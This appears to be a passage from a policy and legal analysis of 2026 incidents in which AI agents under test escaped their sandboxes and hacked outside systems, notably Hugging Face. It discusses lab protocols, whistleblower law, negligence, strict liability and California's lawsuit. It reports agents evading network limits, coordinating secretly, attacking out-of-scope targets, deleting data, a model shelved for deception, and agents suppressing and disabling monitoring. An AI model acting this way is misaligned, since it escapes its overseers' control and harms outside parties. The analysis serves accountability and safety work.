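Anthropic's policy has traditionally assigned formal decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with oversight from the board. Its recent conduct is better evidence of how much authority safety staff have in practice. In April its security team began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work.

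That shows a safety team can interrupt commercial work at Anthropic when its leaders agree. The company also stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of trouble. Its public accounts do not identify who gave that order, so it is hard to tell whether a less senior employee could have done the same.

### The misalignment protocol

OpenAI concluded that its existing categories had contributed to the confusion, because the agents' behaviour was neither an ordinary security breach nor an ordinary safety problem. In August it announced a protocol for misalignment, to be part of its existing incident response plan. The protocol has four parts:

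- **Triggers.** A severity scale will define which behaviours staff must escalate and how OpenAI will respond at each level. Examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another company's security.
- **Escalation.** Reports from employees will follow a set route to the right people, as automated alerts do.
- **Ownership.** OpenAI will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part in a response.
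- **Decision rights.** OpenAI will clarify who can pause or end the activity, isolate systems, order containment measures, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart.

Each part addresses something that went wrong. The team that saw agents using a message board in May would have had a reason to report it and a way to do so. A named owner could have connected that report to the 27 June alert. The on-call staff would have known whether stopping was their decision, and someone would have had to approve the restart in July.

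OpenAI staff who receive the most severe alerts can now end the experiments themselves, and must follow the 30-minute rule on when to pause. These alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together, but OpenAI has not explained what happens if the teams disagree. The rule will work best if one team's doubts are enough to force a pause, because the research team has the most to lose from an interruption.

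Training will have its own thresholds. Depending on how severe the misalignment is, OpenAI will contain the model immediately, or correct the problem during the run or before the next one. Thresholds for training matter because the behaviour behind the July attack developed over weeks of training, and perhaps no single event looked like an emergency.

The protocol's main weakness is that OpenAI described most of it as work still to be done. It has not published the severity levels or named the roles that hold each power. A protocol also helps only if people use it under pressure. In 2025 OpenAI gave lower priority to safety drills, preferring to test its safeguards continuously with simulated attacks. It needs drills as well, because simulated attacks can show whether a barrier holds but not whether an engineer who sees it fail will stop an expensive run.

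### Whether test results can stop a release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's alignment standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

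This is good evidence that internal findings can stop a release at OpenAI, even one with a planned date. The reported faults also resemble the agents' behaviour in July, so the company seems to have acted on what it had learned. It was about to sell its next model, so it had little reason to invent a story about deception to hide a commercial disappointment.

The case is weaker evidence about tests and training, because a release has a date, a formal review and senior people who expect to make a decision, while an evaluation that starts to go wrong at night has these only if the lab arranges them. A lab that shelves a release may also still be using the model internally, where the July agents did their damage.

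The Preparedness Framework's thresholds measure dangerous abilities, and it covers misalignment mainly as a question about safeguards. In August OpenAI said it had begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as part of an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". If that newer standard is what stopped the model, OpenAI could relax it without amending any public promise. Writing it into the new framework would make it easier to stop another model on the same grounds.

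OpenAI soon released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI could have fixed the problem in that time, but outsiders would need the test results for both models to judge whether it did.

### Reviews without blame

Engineers call a review after a failure a postmortem. In a blameless postmortem, reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask why the wrong choice looked right. They don't look for someone to punish. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching its repairs in a way "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", to explain why it would not dwell on how much of the fault belonged to its testing partner, Irregular. It did not describe how it treats employees who make mistakes.

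The best argument for this approach is that a lab depends on its staff to report problems early. An engineer who expects punishment for a wrong decision has a reason to keep quiet about it, and colleagues will learn to do the same. Blame can also end an inquiry too soon. If OpenAI had dismissed the people on call on 27 June, it might have considered the problem solved, even though their replacements would have faced the same unclear rules.

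The argument is much weaker for senior leaders. They decide how many people monitor the tests, which safeguards to remove and how quickly work resumes, and they have time to consider these choices. If reviewers treat every failure as a fault in the system, they may never ask who designed the system. People who gain from moving fast should also bear some of the consequences when it goes wrong.

A sensible division of responsibility would protect staff who make honest mistakes and report them, but not those who conceal problems or knowingly break clear rules. Leaders would answer to the board for the rules, staffing and deadlines they set. A public report could identify the role that made each decision without naming the person, so that outsiders could see which roles had authority and no junior engineer would be publicly singled out for the incident.

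A blameless review also has to explain the decisions in full, because the company gives up punishment in exchange for that explanation. OpenAI's public account falls short because it gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. The account reasonably names nobody, but without that reason outsiders can neither hold anyone accountable nor learn from the decision.

No individual is publicly known to have faced consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned no dismissals, demotions or other discipline in the accounts they published over the summer, and OpenAI has not linked the end of its preparedness team to the incident. The companies' research was delayed and staff were moved to security work, but this affected whole teams, regardless of the part their members had played.

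### Protection for employees who raise concerns

Under the Preparedness Framework, any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to take corrective action when they prove correct. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold very sensitive details. This helps staff notice when leaders have overruled the group.

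California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every three months.

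The 2026 incidents show the limits of these protections. A reported danger has to be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk, which an employee who saw agents leaving notes for one another in May would have struggled to show. The employee could instead report that the company was breaking its own published framework, since the law requires large developers to follow theirs, but a breach is hard to show if the framework makes few firm promises. The special protection also covers only staff whose job includes managing these risks, so an engineer who maintains a package store might not qualify.

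Protection from retaliation would probably not have changed what happened at OpenAI. No public evidence shows that anyone there suffered for raising an alarm or was afraid to raise one. The problem was that teams did not combine what they knew, so a clear route for ordinary reports would have helped more. Legal protection matters most when managers understand a danger and choose to ignore it.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the company would let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The arrangements include discussions with employees and a procedure for resolving disputes. Employees may soon have another way to raise concerns, since an engineer who doubts a decision could mention it to an assessor outside the management chain. This would be most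 useful if assessors can talk to the people who run the tests without a manager choosing whom they meet.

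## Who is legally liable when a test harms someone outside

A person who broke into Hugging Face the way OpenAI's agents did could be prosecuted, but no court can convict an agent or order it to pay damages, because it is not a legal person. A prosecutor or victim has to prove that a person or organisation behind the agent is liable. Most computer crimes require intent or knowledge, and there is little public evidence of either in the 2026 incidents. There is much stronger evidence of carelessness, which is enough for many civil claims.

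Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant in a civil case that developed or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that its own conduct didn't cause it.

### What a prosecutor would have to show

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Act also covers damage to computers, and some of those offences include reckless or even accidental damage, provided the access was intentional. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires proof that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. The defendant need not have had a particular computer in mind, and using software to break in is no defence, because the offence covers causing a computer to act.

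OpenAI's staff intended their agents to break into computers, but only the test's own targets. No public evidence shows that anyone at the company knew of the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July, a week after it ended. Restarting the hacking tests on 7 July may have been reckless, but being reckless about where an agent might go is different from intending it to go there.

A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI was wilfully blind, which US courts can treat as knowledge. The prosecutor would have to show that the defendant believed a fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The responders on 27 June investigated their alert and drew the wrong conclusion, which is closer to carelessness.

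Some US courts have also combined what different employees knew and attributed it to their company. That could matter at OpenAI, where several teams each saw part of the problem. But as far as the public record shows, before 8 July even the teams together knew only that agents were getting around network limits, not that the agents were attacking another company.

Some of the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope, which would be damaging evidence if they were human. But a company normally commits a crime through its employees or other human representatives, and an AI agent is neither. The law holds people responsible if they use someone who can't be guilty, such as a young child, to commit a crime, but they must have the criminal intent themselves.

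The case against Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, looks even weaker, because both believed the test environment was sealed. AISI's staff knew their agents had internet access, but had provided it so that the agents could download tools. Prosecutors usually can't charge a British government department, although they can charge its staff.

A prosecutor would have a much better case if staff learned that an agent was inside an outsider's system and let it continue, because they would then know that the access was unauthorised. This is another reason for a lab to stop the agent before investigating.

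According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face did not yet know who the attacker was, so this contact doesn't mean the FBI investigated OpenAI.

### Negligence in the Hugging Face case

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the harm was foreseeable, and that the breach caused damage that the law compensates.

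Whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care is partly straightforward. California law makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and OpenAI created the risk by running agents that were good at hacking. But courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face's losses are probably mostly staff time and the cost of investigation and repairs, so it would have to persuade a court that the agents damaged its property by taking over its servers, or that an exception applies.

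Breach depends on what a reasonably careful lab would have done. American judges sometimes treat skipping a precaution as negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. To use invented figures, suppose that keeping hacking tests closed for two more weeks would have cost OpenAI $1 million, and that an escape could cause $50 million of harm. Restarting would be negligent if the chance of such an escape was above 2%. Because agents had just taken over an internal server, a court could easily find that the risk justified a longer pause.

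Hugging Face generally couldn't use OpenAI's August reforms to prove negligence. California's rules of evidence don't allow repairs made after an accident to be used this way, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. The rule wouldn't exclude the repair of 5–7 July, because it came before the attack. Hugging Face could ask why OpenAI restarted with the package store still able to fetch material from the internet.

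The earlier warnings are the best evidence that the harm was foreseeable. By 27 June, two groups at OpenAI had seen agents getting around network limits. A claimant usually has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a break-in at another company is a foreseeable result of letting hacking agents reach the internet. OpenAI could reply that nobody could have predicted the unknown software flaws or a joint attack by hundreds of agents, but a claimant usually doesn't have to show that such details were foreseeable.

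Whether Hugging Face could prove causation would depend on which of OpenAI's mistakes it sued over. If it sued over the decision not to stop the run on 27 June, OpenAI could argue that stopping would only have delayed the attack. The restart on 7 July would be a stronger basis, because the agents got out through the same store within hours. Weaknesses at Hugging Face and credentials that its users had left exposed also contributed, but in California these would probably reduce an award without defeating the claim. For example, if a court found Hugging Face 20% at fault, it would award 80% of the loss.

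The amount of damage is less clear. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a statement by Hugging Face that the intruders accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or packages. A claim could also include the costs of investigating and rebuilding, if the court allows compensation for financial losses.

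In its reported statement, Hugging Face described what the agents accessed and said they seemed to be trying to get answers to a cybersecurity test. It did not discuss whether OpenAI was legally at fault. That silence is weak evidence about whether Hugging Face blames OpenAI, because a victim can have commercial or legal reasons to say little.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows some victims to sue, typically when they have lost at least $5,000. But a victim claiming unauthorised access has to show that the access was intentional, and the Act excludes claims for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim therefore looks more promising.

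### The argument for strict liability

Under strict liability, a lab would have to pay for the harm its agents did to outsiders, however careful it had been. US courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. An activity generally qualifies if it is uncommon and carries a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

The best argument for extending the rule to hacking tests is that the lab, not the victim, chooses to take the risk. The lab can also insure against the cost or run fewer dangerous tests. Under negligence law, the victim would bear the loss if a careful lab's agents escaped through a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found.

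Strict liability would also make a claim easier to prove. Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the party that caused the harm held the main evidence. A victim suing for negligence needs internal records to show what staff knew and which precautions they skipped. Under strict liability, the victim would mainly need to prove that the lab's agent caused the damage.

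Courts have good reasons to hesitate, because the known harm was to computers and data, while the traditional rule concerns physical harm. Ordinary care could also have prevented many of the incidents. At Irregular, for example, a simple connection test would have revealed the open internet access, so negligence law can deal with that case.

Strict liability could discourage testing. A lab might skip a risky evaluation and release a model without knowing what it can do, though this is less of a concern if the lab is also liable for harm after release. Small independent evaluators might stop testing altogether because they cannot get insurance. That problem is harder to solve, and it matters because these evaluators provide a check on the labs.

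A legislature could limit strict liability to hacking tests in which a developer has removed a model's safeguards, and require the developer to insure any outside evaluator. That would protect victims without making a small evaluator carry the whole risk. It would also give labs a reason to isolate tests that don't need the internet.

Existing product liability law does not fit internal tests well. It can make a company strictly liable for a defective product, but OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's lawsuit, filed in June, claims both negligence and strict liability. That case concerns ChatGPT, which the public uses, so even if Florida wins, the case would not establish strict liability for internal tests.

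### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs of trouble, and misled the public about its precautions.

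The state does not have to win a negligence claim on Hugging Face's behalf. It relies on two other laws:

- **The Unfair Competition Law** prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. For the fraud part, California generally has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.
- **Public nuisance law** covers unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. A public authority can ask a court to order the responsible party to remove the danger.

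The deception claim looks easier to prove, because the state can compare OpenAI's safety promises with its conduct. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. A court will need to examine the exact wording of those assurances, since vague ones are harder to prove false.

The nuisance claim is more ambitious. A break-in at one company is mainly a private injury, so California emphasises the danger to everyone who relies on computers. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) lists power grids, hospitals and banks among the examples. A broad approach has some precedent. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld much of an order making former lead-paint companies pay to remove hazards from homes. But those hazards already existed, while the case against OpenAI depends largely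 on what future agents might do.

OpenAI can also argue that its later reforms have removed the danger. The state may reply by pointing to what happened after the attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the lawsuit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring.

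California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The gap could support the claim that OpenAI misled the public, but that depends on what both sides count as losing control. The undisclosed cases may include attacks on outsiders, or they may mostly be brief failures that harmed nobody.

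The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If that is accurate, the lawsuit gives California a stronger way to demand records, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand them over.

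The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants the defendants to return improperly obtained money, surrender profits, and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person who received one, as a violation. California courts imposed about $302 million in penalties on Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh by counting misleading communications separately.

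Barmann reports that the lawsuit seeks damages, but the complaint's title lists only an order to remove the nuisance, an injunction, penalties and other equitable relief. Penalties would not compensate Hugging Face for its losses, so it would probably have to bring its own claim or reach a settlement to recover them.

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with the attorney general, according to Boone.

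The argument that other labs had similar problems is a weak legal defence, because a court can find that a whole industry was careless. The argument may also help California show that the risk was foreseeable, although most of the other labs' cases became public only after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's case has an important difference from the others, which is that its staff had seen agents getting around their limits before the worst damage.

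### The Federal Trade Commission and other states

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October it sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages, requesting documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

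On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the commission, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). These demands help the FTC gather evidence and do not mean it has found a violation.

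The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. To prove deception, it would look for misleading claims that mattered to consumers, which is why it looks at marketing. An unfair practice has to cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC might use the unfairness rule against a lab that failed to contain a test, even if the lab made no false promises. But it would have to connect the failure to consumers, such as the people whose data Opus 4.7 downloaded.

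The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban. A more likely result is an order that sets requirements for future tests, with penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order could change a lab's conduct considerably but would do little to compensate people already harmed.

Other states are also gathering evidence. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). A court can penalise a company that destroys evidence after being told to preserve it. Alabama later issued its own subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

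Some of the states' early claims are wrong. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. OpenAI never released the model, though this has little effect on whether the company was negligent in testing it.

### Who controlled the risk

Responsibility is easiest to assign in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI controlled almost everything. In the other cases, several organisations shared control (see table).

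| Source of risk | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's behaviour | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Removal of safeguards | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI, with the developers' permission |
| Network connection | OpenAI | Irregular supplied the environment; both could have checked it | AISI |
| Task and instructions | OpenAI, using tasks from outside researchers | Irregular supplied the scenario; Anthropic's prompt wrongly denied internet access | AISI |
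| Monitoring | OpenAI | Both could have reviewed the records | AISI |

In July, Anthropic wrote that measures on either side could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Because both companies could have acted, neither can easily put all the blame on the other.

The companies' shared mistake is a much weaker defence to a negligence claim than to a criminal charge. Either company could easily have checked whether the machines could reach the internet, which was the most important fact about the test's safety.

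A company that hires an independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's negligence, except in some cases, such as certain inherently dangerous work. Anthropic could not rely on this rule to avoid all responsibility, because it supplied a model without its usual safeguards and told the model it had no internet access. A victim could sue Anthropic over those decisions and Irregular over the test environment.

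In California, a victim can normally collect its full economic loss from either of two negligent companies that contributed to the same harm. Suppose a victim loses $1 million and a court assigns 60% of the fault to Irregular and 40% to Anthropic. The victim can collect the full $1 million from Anthropic, which can then seek $600,000 from Irregular. This protects a victim that doesn't know exactly how the companies divided their work.

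The company that Opus 4.7 attacked may have a better claim for damages than Hugging Face, because the agent deleted records as well as copying data. But the company has weaker evidence that the harm was foreseeable, because Anthropic and Irregular had not had a series of internal warnings as OpenAI had. Its case would depend more on how easily Anthropic and Irregular could have found the open connection.

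AISI made its most important choices deliberately. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI named five possible contributing factors, including some of these choices. These admissions would help anyone who sued. But AISI found no real-world harm, and a court would be unlikely to award damages for the time volunteers spent dealing with the agent.

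If a future AISI test caused damage, a victim could sue the government for negligence by its staff. The victim might also sue the developers, although they did not control AISI's network. The claim against a developer would be stronger if it knew about a dangerous tendency and failed to warn AISI. Anthropic learned on 24 July that Mythos 5 had published malicious code on the real internet, and AISI's tests of the same model began the next day. In a claim over those tests, the court would therefore want to know when Anthropic told AISI about the incident.

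### What contracts can and cannot shift

A lab and its testing partner can decide in a contract who must check the network, who watches the agents and who can stop a run. They can also agree that one will reimburse the other for claims, or limit how much either owes. Assigning duties clearly might have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. The victims of the Irregular tests never agreed to limit the companies' liability, so they could still sue for their full losses. A contract also can't transfer criminal liability to someone else or prevent a regulator from acting. California courts generally won't enforce terms that excuse a party from responsibility for its own fraud or deliberate harm.

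Contracts can help some victims. Lowenstein Sandler advises a company to check whether its agreements with model providers, testing companies and sandbox suppliers require notice of incidents that spread to it. A company with such a clause might learn of a break-in sooner. But many victims will have no relationship with the tester and will need ordinary law to protect them.

Hugging Face is in a different position because OpenAI was one of its customers. It might be able to sue for breach of contract, depending on which terms OpenAI agreed to and which parts of the company they cover. A contract claim could avoid the rule against recovering purely financial losses in negligence, although the terms might also limit compensation.

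A company's promise to reimburse another is limited by what it can pay. If a small evaluator promises to cover all claims against a large lab, a serious incident could bankrupt the evaluator and leave the lab to pay the rest. It makes more sense for the lab to cover risks from the model and the missing safeguards, and for the evaluator to cover mistakes in the environment it builds. Both should carry enough insurance to pay, and the policies need to explicitly cover damage by autonomous agents.
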